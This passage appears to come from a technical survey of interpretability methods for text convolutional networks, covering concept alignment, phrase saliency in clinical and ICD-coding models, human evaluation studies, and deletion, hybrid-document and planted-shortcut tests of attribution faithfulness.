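| Classification | 1999, 1969, 1992 |

To check the alignments, Na and colleagues measured how much each unit's average activation differed between texts containing its concepts and training sentences without them. They divided this difference by the unit's full range of activation, so a unit whose activation doesn't depend on its concepts scores about zero. Repeated concepts scored highest in every dataset. Single copies and real sentences containing the concepts came next, and random sentences scored lowest.

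The result for repeated concepts is partly guaranteed, because Na and colleagues chose the concepts for their high activation on the same repeated text. Real sentences are a better test, but these came from the same training set as the candidate concepts. If a phrase occurs only once, in a sentence they selected for its high activation, it will seem to have a strong effect even if other words in the sentence caused the activation. Testing the concepts on new sentences would avoid this problem.

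Na and colleagues also report that more than 90% of units were interpretable in every layer. They count a unit as interpretable if some repeated candidate activates it at least as strongly as the top real sentences. Repetition makes this threshold easy to reach. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on a five-letter word and 0.2 everywhere else. Its average activation is 0.39 over a 100-character sentence that contains the word once, and close to 4 over text that consists only of that word. A unit could therefore pass by responding to almost any short string of letters, even a meaningless one.

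The choice of candidates further limits the comparison with syntax. In "John hit the balls", the sequence "hit the" is not a grammatical phrase, so it can never become a concept, even if it activates the unit more than any candidate does. A string that starts in one word and ends in the next can't become a concept either. The method therefore matches every network unit with a linguistic unit by design. Testing whether the network responds more strongly to grammatical phrases would require adding other strings of the same length from the same sentences and counting how often the grammatical ones produce the highest activation.

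Na and colleagues identify some units that their candidates can't describe. One seemed to respond to sentences with many commas, and another had no visible pattern. A unit in the last block of the Yelp network was aligned with "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", though each of its concepts appeared only once in the top sentences. They suggest it responded to negativity in general, which no single phrase expresses.

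The first layers had more morphemes and single words, while later layers had more phrases. This may be weak evidence about grammar, because units in the first layers cover too few characters to detect a long phrase. In the translation network, the mix of morphemes, words and phrases changed little after about the fourth layer. When Na and colleagues retrained that network with different numbers of encoder layers, translation quality dropped sharply below four layers but hardly improved beyond six. These results suggest that the middle layers already held most of the information needed for translation.

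Some concepts were aligned with many units. In the last layer of the news classifier, the number of units per concept correlated with the concept's frequency in the training data (0.732) and with the concept's effect on the network's error (0.492). These explanations overlap because the effect is averaged over all the training sentences, and removing a rare phrase changes only a few of them. A phrase can have many units simply because it is common, just as it can rank high by total contribution for that reason.

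### What agreement and disagreement can show

If a reliable method highlights the same letters or words as a linguist, then the linguistic unit helps to predict the label in these texts, and the network found it without being given the annotation. But the network may not use the category the way a linguist does. Godin and colleagues mention an early rule-based tagger that labelled nouns ending in "s" as plural, and so needed a special exception for "mistress". For "mistakes", this rule, a network and a linguist would all base the plural label on the final "s". Only words like "mistress", which end in "s" but are singular, can show whether the network distinguishes the plural suffix from any other final "s".

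The Spanish network did better than a rule that calls every word ending in "a" feminine. It avoided the rule's mistake on 199 of the 243 words where the rule fails, but made it on the other 44 (18%). Neither result could be seen from a high rate of agreement on words that follow the rule.

When an extracted pattern doesn't match the linguistic unit, the network may have missed the relevant letters, especially if it also predicted the wrong label, or the attribution method may have divided the credit incorrectly among the letters. One can check the method by comparing it with others on the same network or, if the network has a single convolutional layer, with the slot scores. For the past tense of "olivat", the method pointed to "i" in the convolutional network and to "v" in the LSTM. Both networks predicted the tense correctly, so either the LSTM used a different clue or the method works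 less well on it.

The annotation can also be too narrow. It marks "or" as the plural part of "kronorna" ("the crowns"), but a reader who saw only the final "rna" could still tell that the word was plural. Training a network only to predict the label doesn't favor one clue over the other.

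## How extracted phrases compare with those people choose

Researchers have also compared extracted phrases with human judgement. In some studies, people rated phrases from a network or used them to complete a task. In others, people marked the relevant words in a text, and the researchers measured how much these overlapped with the extracted phrases. These studies mostly measure plausibility or usefulness, because people can judge whether "alcohol withdrawal" is a good sign of alcohol abuse without knowing whether the network used it.

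### Phrases for medical conditions

Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, trained text convolutional networks to predict from a hospital discharge note whether a patient had a given condition. They used 1,610 notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and trained a separate network for each of ten conditions, such as depression and advanced heart disease. For comparison, they used cTAKES, a program that finds medical concepts in text. Clinicians selected the concepts relevant to each condition, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, used those concepts to predict whether the patient had it.

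To rank the network's phrases, Gehrmann and colleagues took the gradient of the loss with respect to a filter's score for a phrase, rather than with respect to a word's embedding:

S(phrase) = |∂L(1, ŷ) / ∂c_i|

Here c_i is a filter's score for the n-gram starting at position i, ŷ is the predicted probability of the condition, and L(1, ŷ) is the loss if the patient has the condition. They calculated this "phrase-saliency" for every filter and note, then listed the phrases with the highest values for each condition.

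In a network with one convolutional layer, the formula gives a winning n-gram a saliency of (1 − ŷ)|w|, where w is the filter's output weight, and gives every other n-gram zero. This saliency doesn't include the filter's score. Suppose a filter has an output weight of 0.8, and its winning n-grams in two notes are "EtOH abuse" (EtOH is ethanol), with a score of 5.0, and "drug reactions attending", with a score of 0.2. The phrases add 4.0 and 0.16 to the logits of their notes. But if the network gives the first note a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the phrases' saliencies are 0.08 and 0.72, so the weaker phrase ranks higher. Like the gradient norm, saliency also loses the sign of the contribution.

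This may explain some odd entries in the printed lists, such as "Drug Reactions Attending" for alcohol abuse and "respiratory viral infection by DFA" for heart disease. But most entries are clearly about the condition, such as "severe global left ventricular hypokinesis" (weak movement of the heart wall).

Clinicians rated the network's top five phrases and the top five cTAKES concepts for each condition, without knowing the source of each item. Ratings ran from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct indicator of the condition). Over 300 ratings, the network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the concepts 1.90, a statistically significant difference.

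Some of this difference may come from the format, since concept names are often short and general, such as "Heart" or "Chest", while the network's phrases could be up to five words long. The clinicians said that seeing "depression" among other diagnoses helped them more than seeing the word alone. They had also labelled the notes used to train the networks, so the training labels already reflected their definitions of each condition.

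The scale measures medical relevance, which can differ from what a model uses. "Magnesium" is first on the cTAKES list for heart disease, and if the random forest did rely on it, a low rating would penalise an accurate explanation. Gehrmann and colleagues mention a similar case from earlier research, in which a model learned that asthma improves a pneumonia patient's chance of survival. The hospital sent all pneumonia patients with a history of asthma to intensive care, so asthma was associated with milder illness in the data. "History of asthma" would look absurd as a reason for predicting survival, but it would accurately describe what that model used.

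### Snippets for medical codes

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) had a physician judge explanations for International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, which record diagnoses and procedures. Their network, CAML, replaces max-pooling with attention. For each code, it assigns a weight to every position in the note and takes the weighted average of the filter outputs.

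The physician saw four snippets for each of 100 predicted codes, without the names of the methods. Each snippet contained a 4-gram and the five words on either side. CAML's was the 4-gram with the most attention. For a max-pooling network, Mullenbach and colleagues added up the output weights of the filters that had selected each n-gram. For logistic regression, they added up the coefficients of the words. The last method used no classifier and chose the 4-gram most similar to the code's official description. The physician marked every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark it as highly informative:

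| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (CAML) | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling network | 36 | 13 |

The similarity method produced the most informative snippets, although it could not have explained any network's computation. It had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases where it found no matching words, about 12% of all pairs of notes and codes. Even so, its result shows that a physician can find a snippet informative when it played no part in a prediction.

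The max-pooling network's low count comes partly from the method used to choose its snippets. Like phrase-saliency, this method ignores the filter scores. In the earlier battery example, "battery died after" won on two filters with output weights of 0.8 and 0.6, so its importance is their sum, 1.4. If "after a week" won on three filters with output weights of 0.5 and scores of only 0.1, its importance would be 1.5. It would become the explanation, even though it adds 0.15 to the logit and "battery died after" adds 3.22.

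Attention has a related weakness. In CAML, the contribution of position n to a code's logit is

α_n ⟨β, h_n⟩

where α_n is the attention weight, h_n holds the filter outputs at that position and β holds the code's output weights. The position with the most attention can contribute little if ⟨β, h_n⟩ is small, and it counts against the code if ⟨β, h_n⟩ is negative. Ranking positions by the whole product would have matched the network's arithmetic more closely.

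The counts are also uncertain. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to reproduce them from the physician's original annotations, but the record of which method had produced each snippet was missing. They used the released version of CAML, retrained or rebuilt the other three methods, and matched each method with the snippet it ranked highest. On the 99 examples they could identify, CAML's count rose from 46 to 54 and the max-pooling network's from 36 to 46, while logistic regression had 43 and text similarity 48. The max-pooling network was no longer last, so the original study is weak evidence that its phrases are less convincing than those of the other methods.

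### Comparing with words that experts marked

Newer work on medical codes compares a model's evidence with passages that experts marked beforehand. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals marked the evidence for each code in 150 notes. Li and colleagues compared these passages with the 200 tokens that received the most attention in CAML and two later models. The F1 scores, which ignored where the tokens occurred, were 6.5% for CAML, 7.2% for LAAT, which uses a recurrent network, and 8.8% for PLM-ICD, a transformer. Gemini 2-Flash, a large language model given a code and asked to find evidence in the note, scored 37.3%.

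The size of the selection limits these scores. The experts marked about 13 tokens per code on average, so if the comparison is made code by code, a 200-token selection that includes all 13 has an F1 score of only about 12%. But size does not fully explain the mismatch, because in another test PLM-ICD also scored only about 12% with 50 tokens, where a selection that included every marked token could reach roughly 40%.

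Li and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by giving the models only the selected tokens. With 200 tokens, PLM-ICD's precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. The selected tokens therefore contained much of the information required for the model's predictions, even though they matched the experts' passages poorly. Gemini's evidence matched those passages much better, but it does not show what PLM-ICD or CAML used.

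Agreement also depends on the measure used. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports that the best ICD coding model in its comparison found at least one of the correct tokens in roughly 80% of test cases, but exact matches were much rarer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that a mismatch may occur because the explanation is poor, the model is inaccurate, or the model reaches its answer differently from a person.

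### Three tasks for readers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people tasks to complete with the explanations instead of comparing extracted phrases with those people choose. They trained text convolutional networks with a hidden layer on two datasets, one of positive and negative Amazon reviews and one of abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics papers. Crowd workers answered the questions about reviews, with three answers to each question, and graduates and postgraduate students answered those about abstracts. In total, 488 people took part.

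In one task, participants saw two copies of a text, each with up to three phrases highlighted for a different network, and chose the more reasonable network. Both networks had predicted the same class, but one was less accurate. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had trained the less accurate review network for only one pass through the data, and the less accurate abstract network on only one subfield per class, such as quantum physics for physics.

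Another task tested whether people could use the phrases to identify the class the network had predicted. Participants saw only the top three phrases from a text that the network had classified with a probability above 0.9, and guessed the class. A guess counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong.

The remaining task used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and phrases for and against the prediction, but not the text itself. They then guessed the true class.

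Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. A confident correct answer scored 1 and an unsure one 0.5, while wrong answers scored −1 or −0.5. The table shows the average scores of the nine methods:

| Method | Better network: reviews | Better network: abstracts | Predicted class: reviews | Predicted class: abstracts | Uncertain cases: reviews | Uncertain cases: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
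| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
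| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

The decision-tree method trains trees to imitate the layers after max-pooling, then lists the n-grams whose filter scores the trees use.

No method helped much in finding the better network. Grad-CAM-Text did best on reviews, but its score did not differ significantly from those of the random methods, and the workers hardly agreed with each other. On abstracts, relevance propagation with n-grams did best, scoring 0.24 when both networks were right, compared with 0.22 for DeepLIFT with n-grams.

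LIME was best for guessing the predicted class on both datasets. It scored almost as well when the network was wrong as when it was right (0.64 and 0.74 on reviews), while relevance propagation with n-grams fell from 0.45 to 0.08. Context also helped on abstracts, where random n-grams scored higher than single words chosen by relevance propagation or DeepLIFT, probably because even a random fragment can reveal a paper's subject.

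For uncertain cases, decision trees did best on reviews and relevance propagation with n-grams did best on abstracts. The scores were low because participants tended to choose the class the network predicted. Always doing so with the same confidence would give a score of zero, since half of the predictions were wrong. Every method's average score was positive when the network was right and negative when it was wrong.

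### Which task comes nearest to testing faithfulness

Asking people to guess the predicted class from the highlighted words doesn't reliably show whether a method is faithful to the network, even though the right answer comes from the network. A program that was given the predicted class could pass without looking inside the network, by highlighting words that people associate with that class. A faithful method could fail if the network had relied on a reviewer's name or an ordinary word.

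The uncertain cases test faithfulness even less, because the right answer is the true class. In one example, the network classified a computer science abstract as physics. Relevance propagation listed "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics, but the participant recognised them as computer science phrases and confidently chose the right class. The explanation was useful because the participant disagreed with it. The result does not show whether those phrases led the network to choose physics.

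Choosing the better network comes closest to testing faithfulness, because explanations have to reflect some difference between the networks to do well consistently. A program that highlights typical words for the predicted class would score about zero, since both networks predicted the same class and would get the same explanation.

However, that difference need not be the reason for either prediction. Participants tended to prefer explanations with more phrases. This put the decision trees at a disadvantage, because the better network's trees usually selected fewer. Participants also sometimes rejected phrases with awkward boundaries. A filter can select such a phrase, so correcting its boundaries could make the explanation more convincing but less accurate. A faithful method could also score zero if both networks relied on equally sensible phrases. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using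 human judgement in tests of faithfulness therefore still applies, though less strongly than to ratings.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared two kinds of explanation for why a product review was fake, one that highlighted words by relevance propagation and one that a large language model wrote as a short account. Naveed and colleagues report that the written accounts had advantages in understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and decision support.

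The written accounts were designed to match how people think. Naveed and colleagues first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. They then instructed the language model to make its own classification of the review and explain it using cues such as excessive detail and promotional language. The explanation was therefore not based on the internal workings of the classifier behind the highlighted words. In the printed example, the model called a review contradictory because the reviewer had bought the toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday, although a parent could easily have done both.

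A convincing explanation may also add little to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier studies in which an AI system helped people classify texts. It found that, for sentiment, nearly all the explanations offered almost no information that could improve on people's own judgement. This is plausible for reviews, since readers can usually find the positive and negative words themselves.

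Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants to test whether explanations help predict a classifier's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that whole sentences helped the most, while single words with high attribution scores had almost no effect or made predictions worse. This fits Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's finding that n-grams usually worked better than words. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that the language models' answers agreed 77% to 90% of the time across different prompts, including one without an explanation. Much of the models' success may therefore come from their own ability to classify the text.

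Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this advantage by using artificial curves instead of text. A peak or valley determined each curve's class, and a heatmap highlighted its location more or less accurately. Two hundred participants first learned from 20 examples with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more curves. Chance accuracy was 50%:

| Overlap between the highlight and the true location | Correct predictions |
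|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Less accurate explanations made participants' predictions worse, although the difference between 100% and 85% accurate explanations was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern that determined the class. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to the accuracy of their predictions only when the highlighting was fully correct. If the same holds for text, people who find an unfaithful explanation helpful may understand the model no better than those who don't.

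## Whether the extracted phrases cause the prediction

Removing the phrase that an attribution method ranks highest may not change the prediction, because max-pooling can select another n-gram that scores almost as high. To test whether a phrase affected the prediction, researchers change the text or the network and measure how the prediction changes.

### Four kinds of test

Two of the tests change the text. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and let r be the extracted phrase:

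comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the phrase. Sufficiency close to zero means the phrase alone is enough to produce the prediction. To test a whole ranking of words, researchers delete a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot how quickly the probability or accuracy falls.

A planted-cue test adds a known word or phrase to some of the training texts and lets it determine their labels. If the network learns to rely on the cue, a good attribution method should rank it first. Godin and colleagues planted such a cue by adding an artificial character to Spanish words.

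A randomisation test replaces some or all of the trained weights with random ones and recalculates the attributions. If the phrases hardly change, they can't describe what the network learned. This is the objection to some of the modified backpropagation rules. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. For example, a method that listed each filter's highest-scoring n-grams and ignored the output weights would pass, because trained and random filters would give very different lists, but it wouldn't show which class any phrase supported.

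### What deletion does to the battery review

In the review "great battery that works very well", gradient × input credits "very well" with 3.0 of the logit of 3.6. "Great battery" scores 3.3 on filter A, just below the 3.5 of "very well". Suppose that filter A's next-best 2-gram scores 1.0, and that on filter B only "works" in the first slot and "very" in the second have positive slot scores. Masking a word here means setting its embedding to zero. With the logit for "negative" fixed at 0, the network gives these results:

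| Text | Filter A | Filter B | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.60 | 0.973 |
| "very well" masked | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.24 | 0.962 |
| "great battery" masked | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.60 | 0.973 |
| Both phrases masked | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 0.802 |
| Only "very well" | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.953 |
| Only "great battery" | 3.3 | 0 | 2.64 | 0.933 |

Masking "very well" lowers the logit by only 0.36. Filter A switches to "great battery", which lowers the logit by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and filter B keeps "works" but loses "very", which lowers it by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Both 3.0 and 0.36 are correct, because 3.0 is the phrase's contribution to the logit in this review and 0.36 is how much lower the logit would have been without it.

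"Very well" is therefore sufficient for the prediction but hardly necessary. The same is true of "great battery", even though gradient × input assigns it a score of zero. Masking both phrases lowers the logit by 2.20, but masking only "very well" lowers it by 0.36, and masking only "great battery" doesn't change it. The separate effects add up to only 0.36, so no set of single scores for each phrase can reproduce all three effects by addition.

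An exact breakdown of this logit would also score poorly on a deletion curve. Gradient × input ranks "well", "very" and "works" highest, but masking all three, half the review, still leaves the probability at 0.933. Recalculating the scores after each deletion avoids this problem, because gradient × input assigns 2.64 to "great battery" once "very well" is masked.

The result also depends on whether the test measures changes in logits or in probabilities. A fall of 0.36 in the logit lowers the probability by 0.011 here, but would lower it by 0.088 if the logit started at 0.5. A test that averages changes in probability rather than logits over many texts therefore gives little weight to the texts on which the network was most confident.

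### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested attribution methods without deletion. They shuffled the sentences of the test texts and joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents with sentences from different texts. The network then classified each document. An attribution method scored a hit if its highest-ranked word came from a text whose true label matched the network's prediction.

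They ran the test on Yelp reviews with two classes and on the 20 Newsgroups posts with twenty. One of their five networks was a text convolutional network with filters of width 5 and max-pooling. For comparison, they also used newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. The table gives the share of hits for the convolutional network:

| Method | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid posts | Marked words |
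|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, logit | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Gradient × input, logit | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input, probability | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, logit | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Masking one word | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
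| Masking seven words | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIMSSE, logit | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Random word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Relevance propagation and gradient × input on the logit have the same scores, as expected, since the two methods are nearly equivalent in this kind of network. The gradient norm did worse than gradient × input on the logit in all three columns, and Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the norm has no sign.

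On reviews, gradient × input worked better when applied to the probability than to the logit. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between the two logits, so the method ranks words by how much they add to the gap, including words that matter because they lower the other logit. On posts, applying it to the logit worked better. With twenty classes, the gradient of the probability also includes evidence against other topics, and in a hybrid document that evidence may come from a sentence on a third topic.

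Masking one word at a time found evidence for the predicted class no better than random choice in hybrid reviews, but it worked well in hybrid posts. A likely explanation is that max-pooling keeps only each filter's strongest match, so when a word is masked, a similar phrase elsewhere in the text can produce nearly the same value. Based on the random score, about 66% of the words in a hybrid review came from texts of the predicted class, so the review usually contained several similar phrases, compared with only about 21% of the words in a hybrid post. The effect of masking a word can therefore be measured accurately and still be too small to identify the most important evidence.

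LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, runs the network on 3,000 random passages from the text, each one to six words long. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the words in the passage. Because each passage is run alone, a strong phrase elsewhere in the text can't affect the output. LIMSSE is therefore closer to a sufficiency test than a deletion test, which may explain why it did so much better than masking on reviews.

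The hybrid test assumes that the network's evidence for a class comes from texts of that class, but a positive review can contain a negative sentence. A method that highlighted typical words for the predicted class would also pass, without using any information from inside the network. However, the test needs no human judgement about which words are relevant. In the newsgroup data, the human annotator did not mark the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics, although the network had probably learned to use it. The name occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, and relevance propagation did mark it.

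In another experiment, networks read the start of an English sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. A method scored a hit if it ranked the subject highest. The experiment included only recurrent and closely related networks, but it shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the task. When the predictions were correct, LIMSSE scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than always choosing the word just before the verb, while relevance propagation scored between 0.86 and 0.91. LIMSSE's passages are often too short to contain both a distant subject and the words between it and the verb.

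### Deletion scores that give the opposite ranking

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compared attribution methods on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The convolutional network had one layer with several filter widths, max-pooling and a linear output. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets.

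For the deletion test, they masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, starting with the highest-ranked, and calculated the area under the performance curve. A low area is good, because it means that performance fell quickly. These are the averages for five training runs of the convolutional network:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 34.16 | 49.04 | 35.67 |
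| Norm of gradient × input | 31.55 | 49.20 | 35.86 |
| Mean of gradient × input | 47.06 | 62.05 | 64.45 |
| Masking one word | 54.32 | 59.86 | 61.17 |
| Shapley value sampling | 51.78 | 59.69 | 64.72 |
| LIME | 56.16 | 59.09 | 65.78 |
| Random order | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

The paper gives only one set of random scores for all three types of network, so comparisons with the last row are rough. The norm in the second row is the length of the vector formed by multiplying each embedding entry by its gradient, which removes the sign. The mean in the third row keeps the sign and equals the usual gradient × input score divided by the number of entries in the embedding.

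This result contradicts Poerner and colleagues, who found gradient × input better than the gradient norm. It also conflicts with the deletion tests of Arras and colleagues, in which signed relevance lowered accuracy faster than gradient norms on a similar network. Dividing every word's score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the mean can't have done badly for the reason Atanasova and colleagues suggest, which is that averaging many values smooths out the differences between words.

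Another possibility is that the experiment masked evidence against the correct class first. This would explain why, in the table, all four methods with signed scores have much larger areas on tweets than the two norms. The network's F1 score on tweets was 0.730, so if the areas are averages in percent, an area of about 65 means that the network kept most of its performance until nearly all the words were masked. The paper doesn't report which class's scores determined the order of masking in this test, so the cause remains uncertain.

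Signed scores did better in another test from the same study, which used the attributions to predict the network's confidence. On film reviews, the average error was 0.071 with the mean of gradient × input and 0.130 with the gradient norm. On sentence pairs, the errors were 0.110 and 0.140. Signed scores have an advantage here because, apart from the constants, they add up to the logits that determine the network's confidence. The ranking that does worst in the deletion test can therefore contain the most information about the output.

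On film reviews, the gradient norm and the random order had almost the same area. The test set had only 199 reviews, and the areas varied by several points between training runs. The reviews averaged 835 words, and a review that long probably contains many phrases that can replace a deleted one, so deleting phrases in the order of even a good ranking may not lower the network's performance quickly.

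### Comparing trained and untrained networks

Atanasova and colleagues also calculated attributions for networks with random weights. They measured how well each attribution ranking matched the words people had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For gradient norms on the convolutional network, the match on sentence pairs fell from 0.600 with trained weights to 0.339 with random weights, while random scores reached 0.297. On tweets, it fell from 0.815 to 0.596, while random scores reached 0.573.

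Most of the above-chance agreement with people therefore came from training. This is evidence against the worry that gradient norms highlight the same words regardless of what the network has learned. But agreement with people measures plausibility, so the comparison can't show that the highlighted words affected the trained network's predictions.

A related test compared pairs of networks, some trained and some not, on the same text. If two networks had similar internal activations, their attributions should also be similar. For the convolutional network on sentence pairs, the correlation between differences in activations and differences in attributions was 0.819 for gradient norms but only 0.136 for the mean of gradient × input.

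The size of the weights may account for part of this difference. Training can increase both the activations and the gradient norms, which would produce a correlation even if the norms ranked the words badly. On film reviews, random attributions reached a correlation of 0.426, higher than the 0.331 for gradient × input, so this correlation is not a reliable test of faithfulness.

### Predictions from fragments

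The main objection to deletion is that it produces texts unlike any in the training data. If two blanks replace "very well" in "great battery that works very well", the network's output may reflect how it handles blanks as well as the loss of the phrase. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed how strange the results can be by repeatedly removing the word that a gradient method ranked least important, for as long as the network kept its prediction.

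A network was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a passage that contained the answer. It still found the right answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions about passages were reduced to 2.27 words, questions about images to 2.30, and the second sentence in a sentence-pair task to 1.50.

People could not use these fragments nearly as well. Their F1 score on the questions about passages fell from 80.58 with the full question to 31.72 with only the fragment. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a reduced example and a random fragment of the same length, the choices were split almost evenly on most of the tasks.

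The highlighted words also shifted as the text became shorter. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after removing only one unimportant word. Feng and colleagues explain these results mainly by overconfidence, since the networks had never learned to be uncertain about incomplete texts.

These text networks were recurrent, but a text convolutional network can behave the same way. In the battery review, removing the words with the lowest gradient × input scores leaves only "well". With a blank before it, this word scores 2.5 on filter A and gives a logit of 2.0, so the network predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.88. The word accurately shows how this network reaches its prediction, but it is a poor justification, since few people would call a review positive after seeing only "well".

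Feng and colleagues took 50 fragments per class from one sentence-pair network and gave them to another with a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests that some fragments contained clues that both networks had learned from the data, such as words that occur more often with one label. A nonsensical fragment can therefore be a faithful explanation rather than a sign that the test has failed.

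### Less disruptive ways to remove a phrase

The measured effect of removing a word depends on how it is removed. Suppose the average embedding scores 0.5 in every slot, as in an earlier example. Replacing "very well" with that embedding instead of zeros leaves filter B's score at 2.0, because "works" plus the replacement scores as much as "works very". The logit then falls by 0.16 instead of 0.36. Deleting the words can create new n-grams, because the words on either side become neighbours and move into different slots.

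One response is to change the network so that it handles incomplete texts sensibly. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to make uncertain predictions on reduced examples while still classifying full ones correctly. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the average length of a reduced question about a passage grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The question about Tesla, for example, was reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on random fragments of the same length had no such effect. However, the new explanations describe the fine-tuned network, so they can't show what the original one relied on.

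Retraining on masked texts does not directly test the original network. One can mask the highest-ranked phrases throughout the training set, train a new network and measure how much accuracy falls. The new network is trained on texts with blanks, so it can handle them, but it can also learn to use whatever remains. If it does equally well by using "great battery" after "very well" is masked, the data contain other useful evidence, but the original network may still have depended on "very well". The positions of the blanks can also reveal the label if the ranking tends to select different kinds of words for each class. Training one network from the start with randomly placed blanks avoids this clue, but a network already in use would have to be replaced.

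Another option is to replace the phrase with plausible words, for example by having a language model fill the gap several times and averaging the results. The texts then look more natural, but most plausible endings to "great battery that works" are positive. The logit may therefore hardly change, even if the network relied heavily on "very well". The result measures the effect of this wording compared with likely alternatives, not the effect of having no evidence there.

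In *MASE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) also object to masking because the network may not treat the masked text as close to the original. Their method randomly makes each word's embedding slightly longer or shorter, without changing its direction. It then fits a linear model to the changes in the network's output.

In a one-layer text network, this would nearly reproduce gradient × input if the method skipped its normalising step and explained the logit. Making one word's embedding 1% longer raises the logit by 1% of that word's gradient × input score, as long as max pooling still selects the same n-grams. Larger changes could reveal the backup phrase. On filter A, "great battery" scores higher than "very well" once its embeddings are about 6% longer relative to those of "very well", so it would receive some of the credit.

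### Planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* answers the objection by creating training data in which the evidence for some labels is known. It adds new tokens to copies of real texts and labels those copies according to the tokens. In the simplest version, one token means class 0 and another means class 1. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the most complex version, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the last two versions, the paper also inserts one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing their labels, so a token can occur where it doesn't determine the label.

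The altered copies increase each dataset by 20%. Before testing the attributions, the paper checks that the network has learned the shortcut. The network should correctly classify nearly all of a separate set of altered texts, while one trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. The LSTM and BERT networks passed, with at least 99.7% accuracy on every altered test set, compared with 50% for the networks trained on the original data.

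The paper then measures how many of the planted tokens are at the top of each ranking, and how far down the last one appears. Some popular settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Details such as the choice between logits and probabilities, or the baseline for integrated gradients, significantly affected the results.

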